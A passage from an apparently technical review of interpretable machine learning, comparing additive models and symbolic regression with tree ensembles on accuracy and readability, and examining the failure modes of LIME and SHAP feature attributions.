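Smaller studies have generally found additive models close to ensembles in accuracy, with larger differences in regression. GAMI-Net, a neural network that learns curves and pair surfaces, had about the same accuracy as an EBM and other models on 20 regression datasets. *GAMI-Net* (2020) suggests that the neural network does better when the true curves are smooth and the EBM does better when they have steps. A 2025 study by Kruschel and colleagues, which *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026) summarizes, compared seven kinds of additive model with five black boxes, including random forests, XGBoost and CatBoost, on ten classification and ten regression datasets. It found that the additive models had competitive accuracy. The study also scored interpretability using six properties of a model's form, such as smoothness and sparsity, but these scores don't measure whether people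 find more errors.

*FlagGAM* (Zhao and Welsch, 2026) compares an EBM without pair surfaces to XGBoost and a random forest, repeating each comparison on 1,000 random splits of the data. XGBoost had a higher AUC than the EBM on all six classification datasets, but only by 0.001 to 0.023. The largest difference was on German credit data (0.815 for XGBoost and 0.792 for the EBM). The EBM beat the random forest on four of the six. In regression, the EBM's error was 3.5% higher than XGBoost's for wine quality, 10% higher for house prices in Ames, Iowa, and 19% higher for house prices in California.

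Zhao and Welsch also propose a simpler model, which replaces each curve with a few rules, such as "add this much to the risk if bilirubin is at least 5.94". For classification, it keeps at most one low and one high cutoff for each numerical input, and a missing value triggers no rule. It was slightly less accurate than the EBM on all six classification datasets, but it lost less accuracy when data were missing. After the researchers deleted half of the test entries in three datasets, its AUC fell by 0.039 on average, compared with 0.052 for the EBM, 0.056 for XGBoost and 0.109 for the random forest. Because XGBoost started from a higher AUC, the two models then had almost the same AUC on two of the three datasets, and XGBoost was still ahead on the third. Accuracy on complete test data can therefore overstate an ensemble's advantage in a clinic where many lab results are missing.

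### What pair surfaces add

The benefit of pair surfaces varies greatly between datasets. In *BAM*, Koike (2026) compared EBMs with and without them on six datasets. The surfaces cut the typical error from 99.8 to 49.4 for hourly bike rentals and by 16% for California house prices. On Adult, a census dataset used to predict whether a person has a high income, they raised the AUC only from 0.928 to 0.929.

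Achieving this accuracy makes the model harder to read. Koike used the default setting of the EBM software, which allows up to five times as many pair surfaces as there are inputs. With 13 inputs, the bike-rental model can have 65 surfaces and 13 curves, so a person may have to look at 78 graphs to read all of it. Koike also argues that the individual graphs are often too jagged for anyone to compare with what they know about the subject.

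Koike's model, the bivariate additive model (BAM), uses only 15 components. Each is a smooth hill or dip on a map of two inputs, and the training program chooses the two inputs and the position, height and shape. In a three-component version that predicts survival on the Titanic, one hill marks women in first class and one dip marks adults in third class. On bike rentals, the 15-component model had an error of 66.0, much lower than that of the EBM with curves alone but higher than that of the EBM with surfaces. The simple shapes are less useful when each input has a complicated effect of its own. BAM did worse than the EBM with curves alone on California house prices, wine quality and Adult.

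Another way to limit the number of graphs is to choose the pairs better. An EBM normally relies on the FAST ranking. Jia, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models*, use a black box to choose instead:

1. Give the dataset to TabPFN, a tabular foundation model.
2. For each row, hide various combinations of inputs from TabPFN and see how its prediction changes. From these changes, estimate which inputs act jointly.
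3. Count how often each interaction appears across the rows.
4. Fit an EBM with the most frequent ones.

TabPFN makes none of the final predictions, so the finished EBM is as easy to read as any other with the same number of terms. Some terms can involve three inputs, which FAST never considers. In data on used Fiat 500 cars, the method found that location affects the price differently for sport models and other models. A reader can follow this triple because one of its three inputs has few values and the software can draw a separate map for each.

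Jia and colleagues tested the method on 79 small datasets, each with fewer than 2,000 rows and ten inputs. For each dataset, they ranked nine ways of choosing interactions, seven of which were versions of their own approach. When the EBM could have only one interaction, the main version had an average rank of 1.8 in regression, compared with 3.6 for FAST. With eight interactions, the ranks were 4.2 and 4.9. Good selection matters most when a model has few interactions, because a longer list is likely to include the important pairs anyway. The advantage was also less consistent in classification, where FAST did slightly better by AUC with five or six interactions. Ranks don't measure the size of a difference, so the improvements could be small.

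With four interactions chosen this way, EBMs had an average rank of 2.4 among six models on a collection of small regression datasets, ahead of XGBoost at 3.3. TabPFN itself ranked best, at 1.6, so the EBMs recovered only some of what the foundation model had learned.

### MJBoost and effects of three or more inputs

No choice of pairs can help when an outcome depends on three numerical inputs at once. For such cases, Cheon and colleagues developed MJBoost, a boosting method that they published in November 2026. Instead of small trees, it adds up units of this form:

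h(x) = g(φ₁(x₁) + φ₂(x₂) + … + φₖ(xₖ))

The inner functions φ are curves, one per input. The unit adds up their values and passes the sum through another curve, g. If g is a straight line, the unit is an additive model. If g bends, the effect of each input depends on all the others, so one unit can involve any number of inputs while consisting only of curves. Two units are enough for a product, because

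x₁x₂ = ¼[(x₁ + x₂)² − (x₁ − x₂)²]

MJBoost can start from an ordinary additive model. It then adds units one at a time:

1. Compute the errors that remain and choose at random which inputs the new unit may use, up to 12.
2. Try several starting points for the inner sum. One is an additive fit to the errors, and the others are weighted sums of the inputs along which the errors curve most.
3. Hold the inner curves fixed and fit g. Then hold g fixed and adjust all the inner curves together. Repeat.
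4. Optionally drop inputs that contribute little to the inner sum, and refit the unit.
5. Add 30% of the unit's output to the model, and stop once 50 new units in a row have failed to improve predictions on validation data.

Cross-validation chooses among 16 combinations of settings. The final model averages five such models. Because it predicts by adding up curves and units, its functional ANOVA decomposition is the average of theirs. The program can calculate this decomposition without sampling because each input affects a unit only through its inner curve. The calculation treats the inputs as independent.

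Cheon and colleagues first tested MJBoost on artificial data with eight inputs, of which between two and six affected the outcome. In the table below, an error of 1 is no better than always predicting the average:

| True function | Inputs involved | MJBoost | MJBoost cut to curves and pairs | EBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential of a sum | 3 | 0.017 | 0.185 | 0.206 |
| Sine of a sum | 3 | 0.085 | 0.948 | 0.977 |
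| Product | 3 | 0.138 | 1.004 | 1.003 |
| Product | 4 | 0.286 | 1.002 | 1.003 |
| Product | 6 | 0.823 | 1.017 | 1.004 |

The EBM's error depends on how much of the function's variance comes from interactions among three or more inputs. That share is 3% for the exponential with three inputs, 88% for the sine and 100% for the product. MJBoost estimated these shares to within 4 percentage points for the exponential and sine functions, and for products of up to four inputs.

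The exponential and sine tests favor MJBoost because each function is a curve applied to a sum of curves, which is the form of a single MJBoost unit. The product is a harder test because no single unit can represent it when the inputs can be positive or negative. MJBoost did well on the product of three inputs but lost most of its advantage with six.

For real data, Cheon and colleagues used OpenML-CTR23, a standard collection of 35 regression tasks, and tested each model on ten folds. They compared MJBoost with an EBM on default settings and with LightGBM, which they tuned over 12 combinations of settings:

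| Comparison | MJBoost clearly better | No clear difference | MJBoost clearly worse | Difference in average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Against default EBM | 21 | 12 | 2 | −29.1% |
| Against tuned LightGBM | 10 | 13 | 12 | −13.2% |

Tuning would probably have helped the EBM, since tuning and averaging raise its rating by 106 points on TabArena's regression datasets. Cheon and colleagues also developed MJBoost on data that included five of the 35 tasks, but the results for the other 30 are similar.

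In the second row, MJBoost's average error is 13.2% lower than LightGBM's, even though MJBoost loses more tasks than it wins and LightGBM has the better mean rank, 1.49 against 1.80. The average is a geometric mean of error ratios, so one extreme ratio can change it a lot. On data from a naval propulsion plant, MJBoost's error was 96% lower than LightGBM's. Without that task, the average advantage shrinks from 13% to 5%, and without a dataset of Brazilian house prices as well, to 2%. MJBoost was thus about as accurate as LightGBM on a typical task and much more accurate on a few.

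### When the readable part is not the model

On a typical CTR23 task, curves for single inputs and surfaces for pairs of inputs, which a person can read as graphs, reproduced 99.2% of the variance in MJBoost's predictions. Removing everything else from the model raised the error by a median of 4.1%. For house prices in King County, around Seattle, the full model had a typical error of $100,200 on one test fold. The version with only curves and surfaces had an error of $104,100, still slightly below the EBM's $105,300.

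The results are different on the airfoil task, which is to predict the noise from a wing section, in decibels, from five inputs such as frequency and angle of attack. On one test fold, the full MJBoost model had an error of 1.10 dB and the EBM had 1.55 dB. When Cheon and colleagues cut MJBoost down to its curves and pair surfaces, its error rose to 3.41 dB. The curves and surfaces reproduced 84% of the variance in the full model's predictions, but noise levels in the data have a standard deviation of almost 7 dB, so the missing 16% corresponds to differences of nearly 3 dB.

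The EBM was far more accurate than the truncated model, although both consist of curves and surfaces. Training fits the EBM's curves and surfaces directly to the outcomes, so when inputs are correlated, they can make up for some of the missing joint effects. MJBoost's graphs are averages over all combinations of inputs, including ones that rarely occur, and were not trained to predict on their own. An engineer who approved the airfoil model based on its graphs would have checked a function with three times the error of the model in use. Unlike a boosted ensemble with SHAP scores, MJBoost reports how much of the model its graphs leave out, but it counts as readable only when that part is negligible.

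### Which datasets produce a gap

The task-by-task results of Cheon and colleagues also allow a direct comparison between the default EBM and tuned LightGBM. LightGBM had the lower average error on 30 of the 35 tasks. The EBM's error was about 7% higher on the median task. On 16 tasks it was lower than LightGBM's or at most 5% higher, but on six it was more than 40% higher. These tasks show the range:

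| Task | Predicting the average | EBM | LightGBM | MJBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wages | 452 | 380.6 | 380.3 | 380.4 |
| Health insurance | 18.71 | 14.43 | 14.40 | 14.41 |
| Concrete strength | 16.7 | 3.99 | 3.85 | 3.97 |
| Airfoil noise | 6.90 | 1.90 | 1.15 | 1.18 |
| Robot arm (kin8nm) | 0.264 | 0.164 | 0.106 | 0.071 |
| Video transcoding time | 16.1 | 5.60 | 0.79 | 0.92 |

Noise explains much of why the accuracy gap varies between tasks. On seven tasks, including wages and health insurance, LightGBM explained less than 45% of the variance in the outcome, and the EBM's error was at most 4% higher than LightGBM's. On the six tasks with the largest gaps, LightGBM explained at least 84% of the variance. A missing interaction adds relatively little error when unmeasured differences between people make wages hard to predict, but it accounts for most of the error when the inputs almost completely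 determine the outcome. This supports Rudin's claim that simple models do well on noisy tabular data.

But clean data produce a gap only if the outcome also depends on several inputs jointly. LightGBM explained about 95% of the variance in concrete strength, and the EBM was less than 4% behind. The frame rate of a video game, another CTR23 task, depends on the combination of game, graphics card and screen resolution, and the EBM's error there was four times LightGBM's. Cheon and colleagues found that restricting MJBoost's units to two inputs raised its error by 65% on airfoil noise but by only 3% on concrete.

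The gap was also wider on larger tables. The EBM's error was 3.5% higher than LightGBM's on the median task with fewer than 2,000 rows, and 11% higher on the median task with more than 20,000. An ensemble needs many examples of each combination of inputs to learn an interaction reliably, so a small table limits its advantage.

Large accuracy gaps are probably less common in practice than in CTR23. Only eight of its 35 datasets meet TabArena's criteria, according to Erickson and colleagues. The robot-arm and naval propulsion data come from simulators, which add little noise and use equations that combine many inputs. People who work with patients or loan applicants rarely have such data, though engineers may.

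Cheon and colleagues found much smaller differences in classification. Across 32 two-class tasks, the mean AUC was 0.895 for the EBM, 0.894 for tuned LightGBM and 0.893 for MJBoost. A yes-or-no outcome is noisy, since a patient with a 20% risk of death either dies or survives. The EBM was still clearly behind on some tasks. On an electricity price dataset with 45,312 rows, its AUC was 0.961, compared with 0.987 for LightGBM.

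An EBM need not lose accuracy when an interaction disappears on a logarithmic scale. In one task, models predict whether a balance tips left, tips right or stays level, which depends on weight times distance on each side. The EBM needs only curves for the four inputs, without interaction terms, and it classified 98% of the cases correctly, compared with 89% for LightGBM. Models that multiply curves instead of adding them can have a similar advantage. In *Beyond Additive Decompositions* (2026), a sum of at most two products of curves had an error of 7.7 on social mobility data, compared with 17.7 for XGBoost and 20.2 for an EBM. On airfoil noise, a sum of up to ten products had an error of 1.84 dB, better than the EBM's 2.13 but well behind XGBoost's 1.29.

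## How single formulas compare with ensembles in accuracy

On the main benchmark for symbolic regression, the best programs predict about as well as boosted trees, or slightly better. But more than half of the benchmark's problems are artificial, and the program that predicts best on the rest produces formulas tens of thousands of symbols long.

In principle, a formula has an advantage over an additive model because it can combine any number of inputs. But finding the formula is hard, because even the short formulas are far too numerous for a program to test them all.

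### How the search works

Most symbolic regression programs use genetic programming, which goes roughly like this:

1. The user chooses the allowed operations and a size limit. In *Predicting flexural strength of hybrid FRP-steel reinforced beams using symbolic regression*, for example, engineers allowed at most 30 nodes per formula and ruled out powers of powers. Each operation, input or constant counts as one node, so x₁ + 2x₂ has five.
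2. The program writes a population of random formulas.
3. It fits the constants in each one. Otherwise it might discard a formula with the right shape, such as 3x² when the true relationship is 5x².
4. It scores each formula by error and size, and favors the better ones as parents.
5. It creates new formulas by mutation and recombination. A mutation might turn x₁x₂ into x₁/x₂, and recombination might join the numerator of one formula to the denominator of another.
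6. It repeats steps 3 to 5 many times, then returns the formulas that no other formula beats on both error and size.

de França (2025), in *Alleviating Overfitting in Transformation-Interaction-Rational Symbolic Regression with Multi-Objective Optimization*, used a population of 1,000 formulas and 500 generations, which allows about half a million candidates per run. Fitting the constants well improves accuracy, but Aldeia (2025), in *Current Challenges of Symbolic Regression*, found that it can also mean longer running times and larger formulas. Some newer programs do without evolution. *Auditable unit-aware thresholds in symbolic regression via logistic-gated operators* mentions one approach that tries every formula up to a set size.

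A small example shows why the last choice matters. Suppose the training data have five rows, with x = 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and y = 1.1, 3.9, 9.2, 15.8, 25.1. The true relationship is y = x², and the y values include small measurement errors. The analyst holds back two more rows for testing, with x = 6, 7 and y = 36.1, 48.9.

| Formula | Nodes | Typical error, five training rows | Typical error, two new rows |
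|---|---|---|---|
| 11.02 | 1 | 8.64 | 32.1 |
| 4.09x | 3 | 3.42 | 16.5 |
| x·x | 3 | 0.148 | 0.10 |
| x·x + 0.02 | 5 | 0.147 | 0.10 |
| x·x − 0.14·cos(3.14x) | 10 | 0.049 | 0.24 |

The program drops 4.09x because x·x is the same size and has a smaller error. The other four stay on the list. Adding 0.02 makes the formula two nodes longer and cuts the training error by less than 1%. The cosine cuts it by two-thirds, but only by fitting the measurement errors. On the new rows, its error is more than twice that of x·x.

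A program that returns the most accurate formula on the training rows would pick the cosine. De França tested a rule that instead takes the smallest formula whose R² is at least 95% of the best one's. R² is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than the average outcome, and negative for worse ones. In the example, this rule picks x·x. In de França's experiments, the median size of the formulas it produced was about half that of formulas from the other versions of the program.

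### Five comparisons from 2018 to 2026

In *Where are we now?*, an early large comparison, Orzechowski, La Cava and Moore (2018) ran four symbolic regression programs and ten standard methods on 94 datasets with fewer than 3,000 rows each. When allowed to evaluate a million formulas, the symbolic program EPLEX had the best average rank on test data, but its lead over XGBoost, which came second, was not statistically significant. With only 100,000 evaluations, EPLEX was significantly worse than XGBoost. The symbolic programs were 10 to 1,000 times slower than the nearest standard method. The researchers capped the length of EPLEX's formulas at 100 but did not measure the size of any method's models, so their rankings reflect accuracy alone.

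SRBench replaced this comparison in 2021. La Cava, Orzechowski and colleagues introduced it in *Contemporary Symbolic Regression Methods and their Relative Performance*, testing 14 symbolic regression programs and seven other methods on 252 problems. Of these problems, 130 test whether a program can recover a known equation. The other 122 have no known formula, and on these a program called Operon was the most accurate, beating XGBoost and LightGBM with far smaller models.

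That result looks less impressive because, as de França points out, 62 of the 122 problems are variations on one artificial family, the Friedman datasets, with different numbers of inputs, rows and levels of noise. On those, Operon's median R² was above 0.95, while most of the 15 best methods scored between 0.85 and 0.9. On the other 60, the 15 best methods were practically tied, and Operon just missed being among them by median score. It ranked in the top five on 88% of the Friedman datasets but on only about 42% of the others.

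Operon's lead over boosted trees depends heavily on the artificial half of the benchmark, where an equation generates the outcomes. This probably helps a program that searches for equations, while real outcomes such as house prices and hospital stays may not follow one. The results on the other half support only the claim that a good formula can be about as accurate as an ensemble on small tables. SRBench never trains on more than 10,000 rows, so it provides little evidence about larger tables, where the EBM's disadvantage against LightGBM was greatest.

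*SRBench++* (de Franca, Virgolin and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2022 competition that mainly tested symbolic regression programs on skills other than average accuracy. Programs qualified by beating linear regression on 20 datasets, and no tree ensemble competed. Operon was the most accurate on the artificial tasks, while PySR, QLattice and Bingo produced the simplest formulas. Gradient boosting was included only in a side test with 20 inputs, ten of them irrelevant. It did about as well as the leading symbolic programs when a separate method chose ten inputs for it.

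The next revision of SRBench dropped ensembles. In *Call for Action*, Aldeia, Cranmer and colleagues (2025) compared 25 symbolic programs on 24 datasets, running each program 30 times per dataset. Twelve datasets came from the old benchmark, and at most a quarter of these were Friedman datasets. The other 12 involved physical or astronomical relationships. No program was best on every dataset. For the physical data, the formulas closest to the accepted laws had 3 to 29 nodes, short enough to print on one line.

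The main accuracy scores in this revision are optimistic because they use the best test result from 30 runs of each program on each dataset. Someone who needs predictions for new patients can't know in advance which run will be best. The comparison also includes neither XGBoost nor a random forest, so it can't show whether the newer programs have come closer to ensembles in accuracy.

In *Random Symbolic Boosting*, Ortega, Muñoz Contreras and Trujillo (2026) tested their method on the 122 SRBench problems from 2021. It ranked third in accuracy overall and first on the 60 problems they class as real-world. Across the benchmark, there was no statistically significant difference between its accuracy and that of XGBoost or LightGBM. SRBench classes only 46 of the problems as real, so the 60 probably include 14 artificial ones.

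Ortega and colleagues took the scores for competing methods from the 2021 SRBench results. SRBench's maintainers now ask researchers to choose baselines from the 2025 edition, because it includes many newer symbolic programs. Random Symbolic Boosting was also compared with 31 other methods on TALENT, a separate collection of classification problems. It ranked 11th on the 120 two-class problems, behind XGBoost and LightGBM, and 13th on the 80 problems with more classes, where its accuracy was close to theirs.

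### Fitting the data, finding the law and predicting beyond the data

A formula can fit the data almost perfectly without being the true law. Kepler's third law is a good example. A planet's orbital period grows in proportion to the 3/2 power of its distance from the sun. From a dataset of six rows, the closest formula in the 2025 benchmark was

period = 1.98·tanh(0.66a − 0.56) + 0.78

where a is the distance and both quantities are in standardized units. Its R² rounds to 1.00. But tanh never exceeds 1, so the predicted period can never exceed 2.76, however far away the planet is. Under Kepler's law the period keeps growing. An astronomer could spot this problem by reading the formula, but the score gives no hint of it.

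Across the 12 physical datasets, the programs recovered only one known law, Leavitt's relationship between the brightness of certain stars and the period of their pulsation. For data generated from Newton's law of gravitation, the closest formula had an R² of 0.90 but left out the distance between the two masses. A program can search well and still miss the law, because noise keeps even the true law from fitting perfectly, and Aldeia and colleagues note that a more complicated formula with a higher R² may be fitting the noise. On almost every dataset, no program found a formula both shorter and more accurate than the accepted one.

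The 2022 competition tested how well programs recover equations at four levels of difficulty. Most programs reached an R² above 0.9 at every level, but only four (PySR, uDSR, Operon and Bingo) found the exact equation, and only at the two easiest levels. At the third level, the target was the fraction with x₁ and x₂ in both its numerator and denominator. Operon found a formula that becomes correct after rounding 0.19 and 0.21 to 0.2 and rearranging. An automatic check counted this as a failure, although a patient mathematician might have recognized the equation.

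Predicting beyond the training data is a harder test of whether a formula has the right shape. A tree ensemble can't continue a trend, because every tree gives the same prediction for all values beyond its last split. A formula can, and de Franca and colleagues cite evidence that formulas extrapolate better than boosted trees and neural networks. Yet in their own test most programs did badly, often with a negative R². They trained on values of x from −15 to 15 and had to predict values from 15 to 40 for this function:

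f(x) = erf(0.22x) + 0.17·sin(5.5x)

The first term is an S-shaped curve and the second is a small, rapid wave. Many programs found the curve and missed the wave. Beyond x = 15 the curve is almost flat, so nearly all the variation there comes from the wave, and a formula without it can't score much above zero. Such a formula could still be off by no more than about 0.17. Whether that counts as failure depends on whether the user needs the wave or only the general level.

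### When a formula stops being readable

Length is the obvious limit, but a formula can become unreadable well before it fills a page. On one small dataset, de França's program returned a fraction whose numerator included these two terms:

576,891.07 − 576,737.66·e^(1/x₂²)

When x₂ is very large, the two terms nearly cancel and leave about 153. At smaller values, a slight change in x₂ can shift the result by thousands. A reader can't judge the effect of x₂ from either number. The rest of the formula contains sines of inputs raised to the fourth power. The full formula had an R² of 0.87 on the training data and −0.43 on the test data. A shorter formula for the same dataset predicted better.

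Node counts also don't measure how hard nested functions are to understand. De Franca and colleagues compare f(g(h(x))), which has four nodes, with f(x) + h(x)·g(x), which has eight. The second is longer, but a reader can plot each function of x separately and combine the graphs. In the first, the effect of h depends on g, and f then changes the result. A limit of 30 nodes still allows many layers of nesting.

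Correlated inputs cause a different problem, because a short, clear formula can hide which inputs matter. In one competition task, the outcome was a sum of five terms:

0.77x₁x₂ + 1.52x₂x₃ + 1.2x₄² + 0.31x₁x₄x₅ + 0.23x₃x₄x₅

The dataset also contained noisy copies of these five terms as additional inputs, x₆ to x₁₀. A program could save nodes by using a copy instead of building the term itself. PySR's best formula for the hardest version was

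x₁₀ + 1.53x₂x₃ + 1.23x₄² + x₆ + x₉

The formula is easy to read and predicts almost perfectly. But it omits x₁ and x₅, so a reader could conclude that they have no effect, although they act through x₆, x₉ and x₁₀. Medical tables often contain related inputs like these, such as a risk score and the measurements used to calculate it.

Adding many formulas together can make each part simple and the whole unreadable. Random Symbolic Boosting does this deliberately:

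1. It calculates the errors that remain.
2. It writes a batch of random formulas.
3. It uses a form of linear regression to find the weights with which they best predict those errors.
4. It adds a fraction of the weighted sum to the model, typically 10%, and starts again with a new batch.

Ortega and colleagues' program never improves an individual formula by mutation or recombination, which makes it much faster than Operon. In a separate test on six datasets, the version they chose for their benchmarks had a median R² of 0.970 and a median size of 53,600 nodes, which would fill about 18 pages at 3,000 symbols a page. Their most compact version still had 12,500 nodes, and its R² was 0.941. On SRBench, only AdaBoost and the random forest produced larger models. Ortega and colleagues call model size their method's clearest limitation and suggest simplifying the models afterwards.

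Unlike the trees in an EBM, random formulas that mix several inputs do not merge into one curve per input. If the user limited each formula to a single operation, it could involve at most two inputs, and the sum of the formulas would reduce to curves and two-input surfaces. The SRBench runs also allowed deeper formulas, which do not reduce this way.

Kolmogorov–Arnold networks, a type of neural network from 2024, offer another way to get a formula. An ordinary network multiplies each incoming value by a number, whereas a Kolmogorov–Arnold network passes it through a learned curve and then adds up the results. To turn the network into a formula, the user removes connections that contribute little, replaces each remaining curve with a similar standard function, such as a square or a logarithm, and refits the constants. For positive inputs, a product needs only three curves:

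x₁x₂ = exp(log x₁ + log x₂)

A Kolmogorov–Arnold network with ten inputs, five middle units and one output has 55 curves before pruning. If each becomes a function of the form a·f(bx + c) + d, the formula has 220 constants, and every inner function sits inside an outer one. The formula would be finite and explicit, but hardly readable. Neither SRBench's 2025 edition nor its list of methods awaiting the next update includes a Kolmogorov–Arnold network. The most similar method in the benchmark is EQL, a shallow network that uses mathematical operations inside its units and prunes itself down to a formula. MJBoost, which was about as accurate as LightGBM on most regression tasks, uses units with a similar structure but keeps the learned curves, so its results don't show how much accuracy is lost when standard functions replace them.

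Operon is better evidence than Random Symbolic Boosting that a formula can be both accurate and fairly compact. Its formulas are far smaller than XGBoost's models, but they could still be long, since a boosted ensemble can have tens of thousands of rules. SRBench also did not test whether people could find mistakes in Operon's formulas.

The 2022 competition came closer to such a test. The programs had to predict COVID-19 cases, hospitalizations and deaths in New York state two weeks ahead. Maimuna Majumder, an infectious disease expert and coauthor of the paper, rated her trust in each program's best models from 1 to 5, and the overall score combined this rating with accuracy and simplicity. The winner, uDSR, produced a linear model with one interaction, which ordinary regression can also fit. Majumder saw each model's accuracy and plots of its predictions next to its formula, so her ratings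 don't isolate the effect of reading the equation. The ratings also measure trust, and a person can trust a formula that contains an error.

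## Whether the explanation matches the model

An explanation can be wrong about the model or wrong about the world, and the two errors are easy to confuse. The asthma term in the pneumonia model accurately showed that the model lowered the predicted risk for patients with asthma, but anyone who took it to mean that asthma protects people from pneumonia would have been mistaken. Conversely, if smoking causes a disease but a model predicts the disease only from coughing, an explanation that attributes the prediction to smoking names a real cause of the disease but misdescribes the model.

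A formula or a full set of curves is the model itself, so it can mislead readers only about the world. Feature attributions can also mislead them about how the model works.

### Random samples and the size of the neighborhood

Knab, Marton and colleagues (2025), in *Which LIME should I trust?*, survey the known problems of LIME and how the method works. For a table, it goes like this:

1. Make many variations of the case, keeping some of its values and replacing others at random.
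2. Get the black box's prediction for each variation.
3. Weight each variation by exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the original case and σ sets how far the neighborhood extends.
4. Fit a linear model to the weighted predictions and report its coefficients.

Because the variations are random, two runs on the same patient can give different coefficients. Larger samples reduce the differences but take longer. General-purpose SHAP programs have the same problem. Lundberg and colleagues' exact algorithm for tree ensembles removes this sampling error but not the other sources of mismatch.

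LIME's explanation can depend on σ, the width of the neighborhood, even with unlimited samples. Suppose a model predicts a 10% risk for everyone under 50 and 30% for everyone else, and half of all patients are under 50. For a patient aged 45, LIME gives age no effect if the neighborhood extends two years on either side, but a positive effect if it extends 20 years. SHAP gives age a score of −10 percentage points, because the patient's 10% risk is 10 points below the 20% average.

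All three results are correct. They describe the effect of a small change in age, the trend over a wider range, and the patient's position relative to the average. A doctor who sees only the number next to "age" can't tell which of these it measures. *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier studies in which different attribution methods often gave widely different results. Such disagreement lets a developer choose the method whose answer looks best, though it doesn't prove that any of the methods is wrong.

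### Credit for an input the model ignores

SHAP can fill in the unknown inputs with values from the whole dataset, as in a marginal decomposition, which breaks their correlations with the known inputs. It can also use values only from rows that match the known inputs, as in a conditional decomposition, which keeps the correlations.

*Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) shows the difference with a model that simply returns its first input, f = x₁. Both inputs are 0 or 1 with equal chance. Suppose they agree in 90% of rows. For a row in which both equal 1, the calculation is:

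| | Correlations broken | Correlations kept |
|---|---|---|
| Expected output, nothing known | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Expected output, only x₁ known | 1 | 1 |
| Expected output, only x₂ known | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Output, both known | 1 | 1 |
| SHAP score of x₁ | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| SHAP score of x₂ | 0 | 0.2 |

If the program keeps the correlations, learning that x₂ = 1 raises the expected output from 0.5 to 0.9, because x₁ is then probably 1 too. The program therefore gives x₂ a score of 0.2, even though changing x₂ would never change the prediction.

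*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) reports the same effect in a model that predicts death within five years, fitted to health survey data on 25,535 people. The model used age, income, blood pressure and waist size, but not body mass index, which still received credit when the program kept the correlations. An auditor might want this, because if a lender leaves race out of its model but uses inputs that stand in for race, these scores can reveal the connection. An ordinary check of correlations can also reveal it.

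Researchers disagree about which version is right. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue for breaking the correlations. They point out that the SHAP software already did so, but only as an approximation to the version that keeps correlations, and that later attempts by other researchers to improve it went in the wrong direction. Critics object that breaking correlations creates rows that never occur, such as a two-meter-tall adult who weighs 30 kilograms, and that the model may give strange predictions for them. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), Aas, Jullum and Løland argue that this can produce implausibly large scores for highly correlated inputs. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) traces the dispute to whether an input with only an indirect influence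 on the prediction should count as an input at all.

Chen and colleagues think the choice depends on the purpose, and they give two examples. In the first, they fitted a logistic regression to loan defaults and ranked each applicant's inputs by SHAP score. They then replaced up to ten of the inputs with their averages, in ranked order. The predicted odds of default fell much faster when the scores came from the version that breaks correlations. This result was nearly guaranteed for a logistic regression, because each of those scores equals the coefficient times the input's distance from its average. That is exactly how far the log-odds move when the input is replaced with its average.

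The second example used the activity of 1,000 genes in leukemia patients. The researchers simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of the genes and fitted a linear model that used only some of the 1,000. Such a model tends to use one gene from a correlated group and leave out the rest. The scores that kept the correlations spread credit across the group, which made them less faithful to the model but helped them identify more of the 40 genes that determined the response.

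Breaking the correlations also creates an opportunity for fraud. If x₁ and x₂ always match in the two-input example, a model that returns x₁ and a model that returns x₂ make identical predictions for every real person, but SHAP credits x₁ in one and x₂ in the other. The scores depend on each model's predictions for invented people whose x₁ and x₂ differ. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) showed that a dishonest owner can build a discriminatory model for which both methods produce harmless-looking explanations.

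### What exact scores leave open

SHAP scores can mislead even when the inputs are independent and the program computes every value exactly. Suppose a model predicts these hospital stays:

| | No fever | Fever |
|---|---|---|
| Operation | 1 day | 1 day |
| No operation | 0 days | 4 days |

Half of all patients have an operation and half have a fever, independently, so the average predicted stay is 1.5 days. The model predicts one day for anyone who has an operation, with or without a fever. Yet for a patient who has an operation and no fever, the exact SHAP score is 0 for the operation and −0.5 days for the absence of fever. Learning about the operation first lowers the expected stay from 1.5 days to 1, while learning about it after the absence of fever raises the expected stay from 0.5 days to 1, so the two changes cancel out.

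*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that the same kind of reversal can occur in models with only yes-or-no inputs and outputs. The paper calls an input relevant to a case if it belongs to some minimal set of inputs whose values settle the prediction. Irrelevant inputs can receive larger Shapley scores than relevant ones. The paper leaves open how common such models are.

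Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024), in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*, prove a broader result. It applies to any attribution method with two properties:

- **Completeness:** the scores add up to the difference between the prediction and a baseline, such as the average prediction.
- **Linearity:** if one model is the sum of two others, its scores are the sums of their scores.

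SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, a method for neural networks. The theorem also assumes that the class of possible models is moderately rich, which means roughly that a model can change its behavior near one case and make up for the change elsewhere. Neural networks easily meet this condition.

A person might use the scores to answer a yes-or-no question about how the model behaves near that case, such as whether its output rises with a certain input. Whatever rule they use, its worst-case chance of being right when the true answer is yes and its worst-case chance when the true answer is no add up to at most 1. A coin toss does equally well, with a 50% chance for each.

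Two models with a single input show why. Each predicts the risk of default from an applicant's number of credit accounts, and each number from one to five is equally common:

| Accounts | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 0% |
| Model B | 0% | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% |

Both models predict a risk of 20% on average and 30% for an applicant with three accounts, so that applicant's SHAP score is +10 percentage points in both. Closing one account would lower the predicted risk to 20% under model A but raise it to 40% under model B. The applicant can't tell from the score which model the lender uses.

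The theorem applies both to advising people on how to change a decision and to detecting whether a model relies on an input it should ignore. But it concerns the worst case and doesn't estimate how often the scores for ordinary trained models mislead. Several approaches can still work. If the applicant knows that the model is linear, they can calculate the coefficient by dividing the score by the input's distance from its average. The model's slope at a point, where it exists, correctly describes the effect of a very small change. An analyst with access to the model can also compare its predictions with two accounts and with four. Bilodeau and colleagues find that such repeated queries can work better than many complex attribution methods, once the analyst has decided what question to ask.

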